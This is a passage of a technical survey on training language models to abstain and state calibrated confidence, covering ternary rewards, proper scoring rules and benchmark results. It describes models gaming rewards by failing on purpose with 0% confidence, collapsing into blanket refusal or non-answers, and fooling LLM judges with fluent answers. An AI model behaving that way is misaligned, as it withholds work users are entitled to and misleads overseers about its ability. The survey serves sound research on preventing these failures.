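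Developers usually add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but Che and colleagues show mathematically why this may not prevent such a collapse. If *s* is the probability of answering, the reward's push and the penalty's pull on the decision to answer both contain the factor *s*(1 − *s*), which is 0.25 when *s* is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when *s* is 0.001. The pull towards the original behaviour therefore fades as the model stops answering. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps. The theory requires that answering everything would lose points on average, and the researchers built their training mixture to meet this condition. They did not test refusals in free-form text.

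In *Honesty Is a Race* (2026), the model's average accuracy also seems to affect abstention more than it should. The study trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K with a reward of 0 for abstaining and an adjustable penalty for errors. The model initially got 70.1% of answers right, so answering everything would break even at a penalty of 2.34. With a penalty four times that, the model abstained on at least 99% of test problems, including every one it had solved in all eight samples before training. With penalties below 2.34, it abstained on at most 3%.

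A penalty 1.25 times the break-even value did not stop the model from answering, because its accuracy on the training problems rose fast enough during training that answering again had a higher expected reward than abstaining. In these runs, the model behaved as if it compared the threshold with its average accuracy instead of its chance of being right on each problem. Granite's results partly fit this pattern. Its abstention rate jumped from 7% to 78% as the threshold moved from 37.5% to 50%, past its average accuracy of about 47%. But Granite's accuracy when answering also rose, so its average accuracy cannot fully explain the results.

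A ternary reward does not always lead to collapse. *TIAR* (2026), another paper on training models to abstain, cites earlier work in which ternary rewards reduced hallucination rates by 19.1%. When Gao and colleagues applied that method to Llama-3.1-8B, the model abstained on 53.6% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. When it did answer, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 41% for the untrained model with a prompt that allowed it to abstain. This is strong evidence that the model abstained selectively, although the share of all questions it got right fell from 38.7% to 34.9%.

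The KARL method makes the reward for abstaining depend on what the model can currently solve. Abstaining earns 1 if none of the sampled responses to a question is right, and −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one is. In an initial training stage, right answers to some questions earn 1 and everything else earns 0, so that the model does not settle on abstention too early. After KARL training, Llama got 42.7% of Natural Questions right and 16.7% wrong, and abstained on 40.6%.

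One weakness of this reward is that it counts a lucky guess as knowledge. A model that guesses at random eight times on a four-option question has a 90% chance of at least one right answer, and the reward would then penalize abstaining. KARL's training questions were open-ended, which makes lucky guesses much rarer.

### When a model never says "I don't know"

A reward for abstaining does nothing if the model never abstains. Jha and colleagues also trained Granite on open-ended mathematics problems with *r* = −0.25. The trained model got 66% right and 34% wrong, and never abstained. Before training, it abstained on 0.03% of problems, even though the prompt allowed abstaining. At that rate, eight samples per problem would produce an abstention on only about one problem in 400. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only what the model already produces, and this limit also applies to confidence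 values the model rarely states.

The researchers therefore tried teaching the phrase first. In a supervised stage, they replaced a random 30% of the correct answers with "I don't know", and then they applied the ternary reward. On mathematics with *r* = −0.5, Granite abstained on 39% of problems, and its accuracy when answering was 57%, higher than the untrained model's 50% but lower than the 66% it had reached without the supervised stage.

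On MedMCQA with *r* = −0.25, the same procedure raised Granite's abstention rate to 21%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered was 49%, about the same as before training. The supervised stage had taught the model to abstain but not when to do so, and in this case the later reward did not correct that.

A more careful version replaced only the answers to questions that the original model had got wrong, but it did no better on mathematics. As the reward *r* rose from −0.95 to 0.25, Granite's abstention rate rose from 5% to 98%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered never exceeded the untrained model's 50%.

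### Rewarding legal style

A reward can also produce non-answers when it has no term for abstention. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with a reward that did not depend on correctness. The reward compared a response's citations, legal terms and length with the untrained model's averages, with weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3 respectively. They prompted the model to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No".

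On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 0.500, which is chance level, to 0.072. The share of responses with an answer in the required form fell from 90.0% to 10.9%, while average length rose from 107 to 193 words. Among those answers, accuracy rose from 0.556 to 0.657. The missing answers account for the whole decline, since 0.109 × 0.657 is about 0.072.

In the abstract on the conference website, Sahoo and Shenk took the higher accuracy as a sign that the model had strategically learned to withhold answers. They are more cautious in the full paper. The 0.657 accuracy is based on about 35 answers, with a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 79%. On a smaller test set, the same measure fell from 54.2% to 20.0% (one right answer out of five).

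The model may also have run out of space. Responses were limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the reward for length kept rising up to about 308 words. Responses averaged 250 tokens in the second half of training, and the answer was supposed to come last. Testing the trained model with a higher limit would show whether it had learned not to answer or was cut off before it could, but Sahoo and Shenk left this to future work. In either case, the model wrote at length without giving a verdict or admitting ignorance.

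The paper includes a proof that never answering is optimal under any reward for surface features that does not penalize it. The proof assumes that a response can have the same citations, legal terms and length with or without an answer. A long response that ends with the right answer therefore earns the same reward as one that leaves it out. Never answering earns strictly more only when the alternative policy sometimes gives short answers, which earn less because they are short. The proof therefore shows that the reward gives the model no incentive to include an answer, not that it gives the model an incentive to omit one. The token limit could have created an incentive to omit it.

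A reward for correctness would help, but it would have to be large. A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1, while the average late in training is about 1.0, so a right answer would need to earn more than about 2 points for a short reply to compete. Sahoo and Shenk also suggest penalizing missing answers, asking for the answer first, and capping the reward for length.

They propose three diagnostics for detecting this kind of failure, each with its own weakness:

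- The Confidence Theater Score combines citations, legal terms and length into a number from 0 to 1 for how lawyerly a response looks. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98, but it depends almost entirely on length. Once most responses reached the token limit, it no longer helped to tell right from wrong.
- The Citation Plausibility Rate is the share of a response's citations that have a plausible form, such as a year between 1789 and 2025. All 12 case names found in the trained model's responses passed, including "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the real case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. The conference abstract called 89.3% of citations implausible. That figure matches 1 minus the average rate of 0.107, which is low because responses without any citation count as 0.
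- The Regret Gap is the rise in the trained reward minus a scaled rise in correctness. It reached 1.10, which correctly showed that the two had diverged, but it requires an answer key. It also sets its scale during the first tenth of training, on the assumption that reward and correctness move together there. In fact, accuracy on the smaller test set fell from 0.500 to 0.333 between steps 15 and 45 of 476, while the reward rose.

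A simple count of missing answers would have exposed the problem without any of them.

### Do models abstain when they should?

Rewarding only right answers pushes models to guess instead. If a right answer earns 1 and everything else earns 0, guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Gao and colleagues found that Llama stopped abstaining altogether under this reward.

Reasoning models, whose training relies heavily on such rewards, tend to abstain too little. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets of answerable and unanswerable questions. One example is how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose per kilogram is given but the dog's weight is not. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the models they were built from. The reasoning models often invented the missing information and gave a definite answer even when their reasoning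 expressed uncertainty. An LLM judge identified the abstentions, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample.

Those models are now old, but *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in newer open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The reasoning models also abstained less accurately than 83 human participants. The researchers then trained four smaller models with a reward for correct outcomes that also penalized reasoning past the point where the model had worked out whether information was missing. Abstention performance improved by 14.7% on average, and the models kept their ability to answer. Better training can therefore correct at least part of the deficit.

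More reasoning at the time of use doesn't necessarily help either. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested whether models decline robot tasks that they can't properly carry out, and found that GPT 5.4 abstained less as its reasoning effort increased.

The newest models differ too much for one conclusion to fit them all. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 194 multiple-choice questions about Arctic science, each in two versions. One version included the right answer, the other replaced it with a wrong one, and both let the model abstain. The last column below is an estimate based on the paper's reported abstention rates and accuracy scores.

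| Model | Abstained, right option present | Abstained, right option removed | Accuracy when answering, right option present |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.0% | 74.1% | about 92% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1% | 46.9% | about 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5% | 51.0% | about 59% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.2% | 2.1% | about 58% |

Wilcox and colleagues count every abstention in the first version as false, but a model that doesn't know which option is right has good reason to abstain. Astra's high accuracy suggests it answered mainly when it had good grounds, though it got fewer questions right in total than Sol, which answered almost everything. Claude Sonnet 5 declined nearly half the questions, yet was about as accurate on the rest as Sol was on all of them. There is little sign that abstaining made Sonnet's answers more reliable, but the models may differ in what they know, so the comparison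 doesn't prove that Sonnet abstained indiscriminately.

Removing the right option raised abstention by only 5.05 percentage points on average across the eight models. The increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable 5.1. Even Astra chose one of the four wrong options 26% of the time. If it had known the answers it gave in the first version, it should have noticed more often that they were missing. Its decision to abstain may depend more on the question than on the options. Errors in the questions may also have affected the results, since language models wrote and checked them and no domain expert reviewed them.

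Astra did better in *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark of causal reasoning for data-science agents. In one part of the benchmark, it was the only one of twelve models to abstain correctly on every type of unanswerable question in both a realistic and a hard exam. In the same part of the realistic exam, Claude Opus 4.8 abstained correctly on 86.7% of one type of question but only 11.1% of two closely related types.

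The choice of measure matters as much here as it does for hedges. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, defines a model's hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, so a model that never answers scores a perfect 0%. MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, has the lowest rate on the company's leaderboard, at 1%. Artificial Analysis also publishes an index that adds a point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, so a model that always abstains scores 0. Astra leads that index with 44, just ahead of Fable 5.1.

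A model can abstain poorly even when it has a usable estimate of its own uncertainty. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) told models that they would lose points for wrong answers and asked how confident they were. Their stated confidence was often informative, yet they kept answering when the penalty was high. They would have lost far fewer points if a simple rule had decided when to abstain based on their stated confidence.

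## Which scoring rules make honest confidence the best policy?

"I don't know" divides questions into those a model will answer and those it won't. A stated probability tells the user more, and software can still score it on any question with an answer key. The reward for it needs two formulas. A model that states confidence *c* earns f(c) if its answer is right and g(c) if it is wrong. If *p* is the true chance that the answer is right, the model earns on average

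E(c, p) = p × f(c) + (1 − p) × g(c)

For a proper scoring rule, this average is highest when *c* equals *p*.

### Squared error and absolute error

The Brier score becomes a reward with a minus sign in front of it, so that f(c) = −(1 − c)² and g(c) = −c². Putting these into the formula and rearranging gives

E(c, p) = −(c − p)² − p(1 − p)

The stated confidence affects only the first term, which is 0 when *c* equals *p* and negative otherwise. Honest confidence therefore scores highest, whatever *p* is.

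Absolute error looks just as reasonable. The model would lose 1 − *c* for a right answer and *c* for a wrong one, which gives

E(c, p) = −p + (2p − 1) × c

The expected loss is a straight line in the stated confidence *c*, so the model does best to claim 100% confidence when its chance of being right, *p*, is above 0.5, and 0% when *p* is below 0.5. A model with a 70% chance of being right would lose 0.42 on average by saying so, but only 0.30 by claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, it would lose 0.21 by being honest and 0.30 by claiming certainty.

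The problem arises because the rule compares confidence with a single outcome, which is either 0 or 1. The MetaFaith measure of faithfulness also uses absolute gaps, but it compares the confidence conveyed by a model's wording with the share of repeated answers that agree. If that share is 0.7, the gap is smallest when the wording conveys 0.7 confidence.

### When failing on purpose pays

These calculations treat the answer as fixed. In reinforcement learning, the policy also chooses the answer, and it can choose a bad one. Suppose it has a 30% chance of getting a question right. Under the Brier score alone, an honest attempt gets an average reward of −0.21, while writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence gets 0, the highest possible reward. If the chance of being right is p, an honest attempt averages −p(1 − p), which is below 0 whenever there is any doubt. Failing on purpose therefore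 gets a slightly higher reward even on a question the model would get right 99% of the time.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this behaviour confidence reward hacking. When they trained Qwen2.5-3B with the Brier score as its only reward, its accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on all four datasets. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, saw the same collapse in a 7-billion-parameter model they had already trained to answer correctly. It began to give empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which earned it a perfect 0 on both expected calibration error (ECE) and the Brier score.

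An obvious remedy is to add 1 point for a right answer. The extra point does not depend on *c*, so honest confidence is still the best confidence to state. But the average reward for an honest attempt is now

p − p(1 − p) = p²

At a 30% chance of being right, this is 0.09. Failing on purpose still earns 0, so the incentive to fail is gone.

The same remedy does not work for every proper scoring rule. The log score, with f(c) = ln c and g(c) = ln(1 − c), is also proper. With 1 point added for a right answer, an honest attempt at the 30% question earns

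0.3 + 0.3 × ln 0.3 + 0.7 × ln 0.7 ≈ −0.31

The table gives the average reward for an honest attempt under each rule. Failing on purpose with 0% confidence earns 0 under all of them.

| Chance of being right | Brier alone | Brier plus 1 | Log plus 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | −0.23 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | −0.19 |
| 70% | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

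Under the log score plus 1, a model scores higher on average by deliberately failing any question it has less than about a 65% chance of answering correctly.

### How large the reward for a right answer must be

Damani and colleagues call training with the Brier score plus 1 "reinforcement learning with calibration rewards", or RLCR. They prove that for any answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the chance that the answer is right. They also prove that among answers with honest confidence, the one most likely to be right has the highest expected reward.

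The second result depends on how the honest reward changes as *p* rises. The model would adjust its stated confidence too, but a tiny change in *c* makes no difference to the reward at the top of the curve, where *c* equals *p*. The honest reward therefore changes at the rate f(p) − g(p), the difference between the rewards for a right and a wrong answer. Better answers increase the honest reward as long as a right answer receives at least as much reward as a wrong one with the same stated confidence.

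The Brier score alone fails this test. At 30% confidence, a right answer scores −0.49 and a wrong one −0.09, because 30% is closer to 0 than to 1. The extra point for a right answer raises its score to 0.51. At confidence *c*, a wrong answer's Brier score is 1 − 2*c* higher than a right one's. This difference is never more than 1, so 1 point is enough to offset it at every confidence level.

For the log score, the difference is ln((1 − c) ÷ c), which grows without limit as *c* approaches 0, so no fixed reward for correctness is large enough for every confidence value. But the difference grows slowly, and a reward of 5 points would be enough for any confidence above about 0.7%. A developer can therefore use the log score safely by rewarding correct answers enough and not allowing confidence values too close to 0.

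### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often have good reason to doubt its answer. For comparison, they trained the same model with 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and asked for its confidence only afterwards. They tested the models on the original HotpotQA and six other datasets.

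| | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| HotpotQA, correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 |
| Other datasets, before training | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Other datasets, correctness reward | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Other datasets, RLCR | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

RLCR reduced accuracy very little, as one would hope from the theorem. With the correctness reward alone, AUROC was no better than chance, so the model's confidence did not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Training on mathematics had similar effects. RLCR had an accuracy of 72.7% and an ECE of 0.10, compared with 72.9% and 0.26 for the correctness reward.

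Most of the improvement came from removing overconfidence. On HotpotQA, the Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21. A model with RLCR's accuracy would score about 0.24 by giving every answer 62% confidence. The remaining 0.03 comes from assigning higher confidence to better answers than to worse ones. On unfamiliar datasets, the average calibration error is still large, at 0.21.

A separate classifier, trained to predict when the correctness-trained model was right, is a fairer comparison than that model's own untrained confidence. On HotpotQA, the classifier did nearly as well as RLCR, with an ECE of 0.07 and an AUROC of 0.66. On mathematics, its AUROC was better, at 0.78 against RLCR's 0.67. RLCR's advantage was clearest for the HotpotQA-trained models on the other six datasets, where the classifier's AUROC dropped to 0.58. The results also depend on the model, as RLCR lowered ECE on HotpotQA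 to 0.09 in OLMo-2-7B but only to 0.23 in Qwen3-8B.

Under the RLCR prompt, the model writes an analysis of possible errors before it gives its confidence value. The analysis helped calibration a little, but the reward for the confidence value mattered far more. When Damani and colleagues told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA rose from 0.03 to 0.09. When they asked the correctness-trained model to write one, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34.

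On mathematics, the analyses were mostly generic and rarely referred to particular steps of the solution. The confidence number had become more informative, but the text remained close to a surface marker, which makes sense because the reward did not score its content. To improve the text, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on 500 analyses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. This raised AUROC on mathematics to 0.78 but lowered accuracy on unfamiliar datasets to 43.8%, often because the model found the right answer and then put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding one line to the prompt brought accuracy back up to 49.8%.

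If a question has only one right answer, a model's confidence in the different answers it gives across repeated attempts should total no more than 100%, which provides another check on honesty. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. On less familiar data they were often higher, though closer to 100% than the correctness-trained model's.

Damani and colleagues also used the Brier score without a reward for correctness. They started from the correctness-trained model and applied the Brier reward only to the tokens of the analysis and the confidence value, so that training did not directly reinforce bad answers. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and ECE fell to 0.08. But AUROC was only 0.53, so the model had learned roughly how often it was right overall, while its confidence barely distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones.

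### The log score in a guessing game

Damani and colleagues built a game of chance to test the predicted failure of the log score. The model sees up to five draws from a set of five options with unknown probabilities, then must predict the next draw and state its confidence. It may also answer −1, which is never right, with 0% confidence. Even the best guess is often wrong, so most rounds fall in the range where the log score plus 1 rewards failing on purpose.

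After training on 10,000 rounds, the log version answered −1 almost every time. Its accuracy was 0%, but its ECE and Brier score were both 0, the best possible values. The Brier version kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time, with an ECE of 0.02.

This experiment confirms the theory under conditions that make the hack easy to find, because the prompt offered −1 to a model that was "really unsure". On HotpotQA, without that offer, the log version reached 59.5% accuracy and an ECE of 0.07, and the researchers saw no sign of hacking. They suggest that hacking depends on the data and model size.

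### Schemes that leave no reason to fail

RLCR pays the same extra point for every right answer, but a developer might want to pay more for confident right answers than for hesitant ones. Tan and colleagues work out which pairs of f and g are safe in this more general case. They call a pair strictly non-hackable if it meets three conditions:

- Interpretability: as stated confidence rises, the reward for a right answer rises and the reward for a wrong one falls.
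- Proper scoring: honest confidence earns more than any other.
- Best effort: the honest reward, E(p, p), rises with *p*.

The last condition rules out a kind of sabotage that measuring calibration would not reveal. Suppose a model could get 80% of some questions right, but spoils half its answers at random and states 40% confidence in each. It is right 40% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Only a reward that rises with *p* gives it an incentive to answer every question as well as it can.

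A weaker version of the definition allows ties, so a rule that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever the stated confidence, counts as non-hackable. Such a rule gives the model no incentive to fail, but also none to state its confidence honestly, so a developer who wants informative confidence levels needs the strict version.

Theorem 1 of the paper turns the definition into a test. Write f′ and g′ for the rates at which f and g change as *c* rises. A pair is weakly non-hackable if and only if

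1. f′(c) ÷ (c − 1) and g′(c) ÷ c are equal at every confidence,
2. their common value, h(c), is never positive, and
3. a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one as confidence approaches 0.

If h(c) is negative everywhere, the pair is strictly non-hackable. The equality in step 1 follows from setting the slope of the expected reward to zero at *c* = *p*. For the Brier score, f′(c) = 2(1 − c) and g′(c) = −2c, so both ratios are −2. For absolute error, the ratios are 1 ÷ (c − 1) and −1 ÷ c, which agree only at *c* = 0.5, so the rule fails.

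Step 3 has to hold only near zero confidence. The reward for a right answer never falls as confidence rises, and the reward for a wrong answer never rises, so if a right answer is rewarded at least as much as a wrong one near zero, the same is true at every higher confidence.

If calibration has too much weight in the reward, a wrong answer can earn more than a right one. With a Brier weight of *k* and a stated confidence of *c*, a right answer earns 1 − k(1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −kc². At zero confidence, these come to 1 − *k* and 0, so *k* must not exceed 1. At *k* = 2, an honest attempt with probability *p* of being right earns 2p² − p on average, which is negative whenever *p* is below 0.5, while a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns 0. A developer who doubled the weight from 1 to 2 to make a model more honest would therefore give it a reason to fail every question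 it is more likely than not to get wrong.

The log score meets the conditions if its weight is small enough for the confidence values the model can state. In the experiments of Tan and colleagues, the lowest such value was 1/202, or about 0.5%. With a weight of about 0.19, the log score meets the conditions at every confidence above 1/203, so the model could not state a confidence low enough that failing would earn more reward. The model's accuracy stayed close to that of a model trained for correctness alone.

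### Giving up on the hard questions

A model can exploit a bad reward without collapsing completely. In the same paper's experiments on ordinary datasets, Qwen2.5-3B gave up mostly on questions it found hard. The table shows the model's accuracy on a version of HotpotQA from which the researchers removed two source paragraphs at random.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
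| Brier weight 1, plus 1 | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Brier weight 2, plus 1 | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Log score, plus 1 | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

With a Brier weight of 2, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones. The log score did more damage, as the theory predicts, because it rewards deliberate failure more than an honest attempt whenever the chance of success is below 65%, compared with 50% for the Brier score. Late in training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence.

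Partial hacking of this kind is easy to miss. Training usually improves a model's accuracy on the questions it still attempts, so its overall accuracy could rise even as it stops attempting the rest. Tan and colleagues found the losses by splitting the results by difficulty and comparing them with those of a model trained for correctness alone.

The effect of the incentive varied by dataset. On DeepMath, a set of mathematics problems, the two unsafe rewards drove accuracy to almost 0% in every difficulty group. On BigMath, also a set of mathematics problems, a Brier weight of 2 lowered accuracy on hard problems only slightly, from 32.3% to 31.9%, even though failing on purpose would have earned a higher reward on most of them. On HotpotQA with its sources included, neither reward did much harm.

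Average accuracy may explain part of this. With the correctness reward, the model got about 66% of the intact HotpotQA questions right, which is above the break-even point of both unsafe rewards. On DeepMath it got no more than 53% right in any group. This explanation would fit the results of *Honesty Is a Race*, where abstention also seemed to depend on average accuracy. Four datasets are too few to be sure, and Tan and colleagues leave the question open.

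Whether "Unknown" counts as a failure depends on the application. If the source paragraph is missing, many users would prefer that answer to a guess. The paper therefore also describes how to deliberately favor abstention below a chosen confidence *t*, by subtracting f(t) from the reward for every right answer and g(t) from the reward for every wrong one.

But the break-even point may not be where a developer expects it. Applied to the RLCR reward, this change makes an honest attempt worth (p − t)². If "Unknown" counts as a wrong answer with 0% confidence, it is worth t². The paper doesn't do this calculation, but it follows that an attempt gets a higher reward only when *p* is above 2*t*. With *t* set at 30%, the model maximizes its reward by answering "Unknown" whenever *p* is below 60%.

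### Overconfident and underconfident schemes

Honest confidence is the best policy under every strictly non-hackable scheme, but the schemes differ in how much expected reward a model loses by misstating its confidence. Tan and colleagues order them from overconfident to underconfident. For a model with a 70% chance of being right, the table shows the loss from stating 50% or 90% instead under the RLCR reward, Overconfidence-4, and the Brier-log hybrid, which has f(c) = c and g(c) = c + ln(1 − c).

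| Scheme | Loss from stating 50% | Loss from stating 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.024 | 0.018 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.047 | 0.130 |

The hybrid penalizes overstating confidence by 20 points nearly three times as much as understating it by 20, so a model that is unsure of its chances does better to understate its confidence. This might suit medical advice, for example, where false confidence does more harm than needless doubt.

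The trained models mostly followed the predicted order. Those trained near the overconfident end of the range tended to state higher confidence relative to their accuracy, across three small models and several datasets. The exception was Qwen3-4B on DeepMath, where many responses had an invalid format.

On one dataset, DeepMath's easy problems, Qwen2.5-3B reached only 33.1% accuracy with the hybrid, compared with 53.1% with the correctness reward. The hybrid is strictly non-hackable, so in theory the model had no incentive to fail on purpose.

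One possible explanation is that the hybrid gives the model little reason to improve when its confidence is low. At 10% confidence, a right answer earns only 0.11 more than a wrong one under the hybrid, compared with 0.20 under RLCR and 1 under the correctness reward. RLCR's accuracy on the same problems was between the other two, at 51.1%. On the other datasets, the hybrid lowered accuracy by at most about three points in any group.

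### Stated confidence as a series of bets

A different approach starts from abstention. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai and colleagues propose that tests of language models state a confidence threshold *t* in their instructions. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t ÷ (1 − t). Answering then earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t ÷ (1 − t)

The expected score from answering is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 50% gives a penalty of 1, the same as in the ternary reward that gives zero for abstaining, and a threshold of 90% gives a penalty of 9. Tests such as GPQA and MMLU-Pro encourage guessing because they give no credit for "I don't know". Stating the threshold also tells the model how confident it should be before answering, whereas a hidden penalty leaves it to guess.

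Training with a single abstention threshold teaches a model whether its chance of answering each question correctly is above or below that threshold. Damani and colleagues trained a model with a fixed reward for abstaining and a threshold of 50%, then asked it for its confidence. Its expected calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, barely better than the 0.37 of the model trained for correctness.

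Many thresholds together can teach the whole scale. Suppose a model states a confidence *c*, and the scorer treats this as a decision to answer at every threshold up to *c* and to abstain at every threshold above it. Stating 60% is then like accepting every bet that requires a chance of success of 60% or less. The scorer averages the results, giving each threshold a weight w(t):

f(c) = ∫₀ᶜ w(t) dt

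g(c) = −∫₀ᶜ w(t) × t ÷ (1 − t) dt

With the weight w(t) = 2(1 − t), the factor 1 − *t* cancels in the second integral, and the results are

f(c) = 2c − c² = 1 − (1 − c)²

g(c) = −c²

These are the RLCR rewards, so adding a point for correctness to the Brier score gives the same rule as averaging penalties over many thresholds. Honesty is best under this rule because a model with a 60% chance of being right gains on average from each bet below 60% and loses on average from each bet above it, so it should accept only the bets below 60%.

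Tan and colleagues prove that every weakly non-hackable scheme has this form, apart from fixed amounts added for right and wrong answers, with the amount for right answers at least as large. The weights determine where a scheme falls between overconfident and underconfident. Equal weight on all thresholds gives the Brier-log hybrid, which counts high thresholds more heavily than RLCR does. Penalties at those thresholds are severe, which is why the hybrid penalizes overconfidence so heavily. A developer whose users act on an answer only when the model is at least 90% sure could put more weight around that threshold, where an error in the stated confidence would change whether users act.

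### What the theorems assume

All these results assume that a checker can tell right answers from wrong ones. If it makes mistakes, the best policy is to state the chance that the checker will accept the answer. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the checker rejects every wrong answer but also one right answer in ten because of how it is worded. The model then gets the highest expected score by stating 81% confidence. Damani and colleagues limited their mathematics problems to those with numerical answers partly to avoid such errors.

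This problem is harder to avoid when an LLM judge replaces the answer key, because a proper scoring rule then rewards a model for predicting the judge's verdicts, including the mistaken ones. If a fluent answer can mislead the judge, the model scores highest by giving that answer and stating high confidence in it.

The theorems also assume a single answer that is entirely right or entirely wrong. A summary with nine correct claims and one false one has no single outcome to compare with the stated confidence. Scoring each sentence separately can avoid this problem, but it still requires judging whether each sentence is correct.

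The theorems show which policy earns the most reward, but training may not find it. Partly for this reason, both research teams removed GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. The size of the rewards matters in a proper scoring rule because an occasional large loss has to outweigh many small gains. Dividing by the standard deviation can shrink the large losses, since a group that contains one also has a large standard deviation.

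A reward also cannot supply knowledge that the model lacks. To state the right confidence for each question, the model needs some internal sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. Without one, it does best under any proper scoring rule by stating its average accuracy every time.

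## Why can stated confidence barely vary even under a proper scoring rule?

Models can repeat a few confidence values even when varying them would earn more reward, and ECE can't reveal the loss.

Suppose half the questions in a test are easy for a model and half are hard, and it gets 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones right on average, or 55% overall. Its ECE is 0 whether it states 55% confidence every time or states 90% on the easy questions and 20% on the hard ones. The Brier score is 0.2475 in the first case and 0.125 in the second.

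The difference comes from one of the three parts of the Brier score:

Brier score = calibration loss − resolution + uncertainty

To calculate them, sort the answers into groups with the same stated confidence.

- Calibration loss is the squared gap between a group's stated confidence and its accuracy, averaged over all answers.
- Resolution is the squared gap between a group's accuracy and the overall accuracy, averaged the same way.
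- Uncertainty is the overall accuracy times the overall error rate, here 0.55 × 0.45. It doesn't depend on the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Calibration loss | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 90% | 0.1225 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.37 |
| Always 55% | 0 | 0 | 0.2475 | 0.2475 |
| 90% if easy, 20% if hard | 0 | 0.1225 | 0.2475 | 0.125 |
| 95% if easy, 70% if hard | 0.1263 | 0.1225 | 0.2475 | 0.2513 |

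A constant answer has no resolution, because it puts every question in one group. The last row has the same resolution and AUROC (0.85) as the row above it, but its stated confidence on hard questions is so inflated that it scores slightly worse than always saying 55%.

Most models start out overconfident, as in the first row. Changing to a constant 55% improves the score by 0.1225, and then changing to 90% and 20% improves it by the same amount again. The first step only requires stating the same lower confidence on every question, while the second requires telling easy questions from hard ones. As with Granite's abstentions, the model can get much of the reward from a blanket change. The second step is also worth less when the questions are similar in difficulty, and would improve the score by only 0.0025 if the chances of a correct answer were 60% and 50%.

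### Where the repeated number settles

The best constant confidence is the model's overall accuracy, so it is near 50% only if the model is right about half the time. A policy that minimizes its worst possible loss would also state 50%. The loss at 50% is 0.25 whether the answer is right or wrong, while the loss for a wrong answer is 0.3025 at 55% and 0.81 at 90%. But reinforcement learning normally maximizes average reward, so it doesn't favor 50% for this reason unless the developer adds a penalty for large losses.

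Some trained models come close to giving their average accuracy as their confidence on every question. Wang and colleagues tested DCPO, a confidence-training method, on DROP, a reading test on which the model was right 83% of the time. The model's confidence clustered around that figure, so its ECE was only 0.02, but its AUROC was 0.59, not far above chance.

With another method, CoCA, the same base model was right on 64.9% of HotpotQA questions and had a Brier score of 0.2277. Stating 64.9% confidence on every question would have scored 0.2278. The model did vary its confidence, with an AUROC of 0.56, but calibration error offset nearly all of the gain in resolution.

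### Why a narrow range persists in training

More often in the same study, the models' stated confidence was already clustered at high values before confidence training began. Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on a set of mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a confidence below 0.5, and even wrong answers mostly had high confidence. The researchers call this starting distribution the model's confidence prior.

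They then trained Qwen3-8B with the RLCR reward. In the training curves for RLCR, CoCA and DCPO, ECE fell from 0.24–0.26 to 0.08–0.14, but AUROC also fell, from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68. The models had lowered their confidence overall without getting better at ranking their answers. The RLCR model was the one whose confidence barely fell from Math500 to MinervaMath, where it stated about 75% confidence on average but was right 52% of the time.

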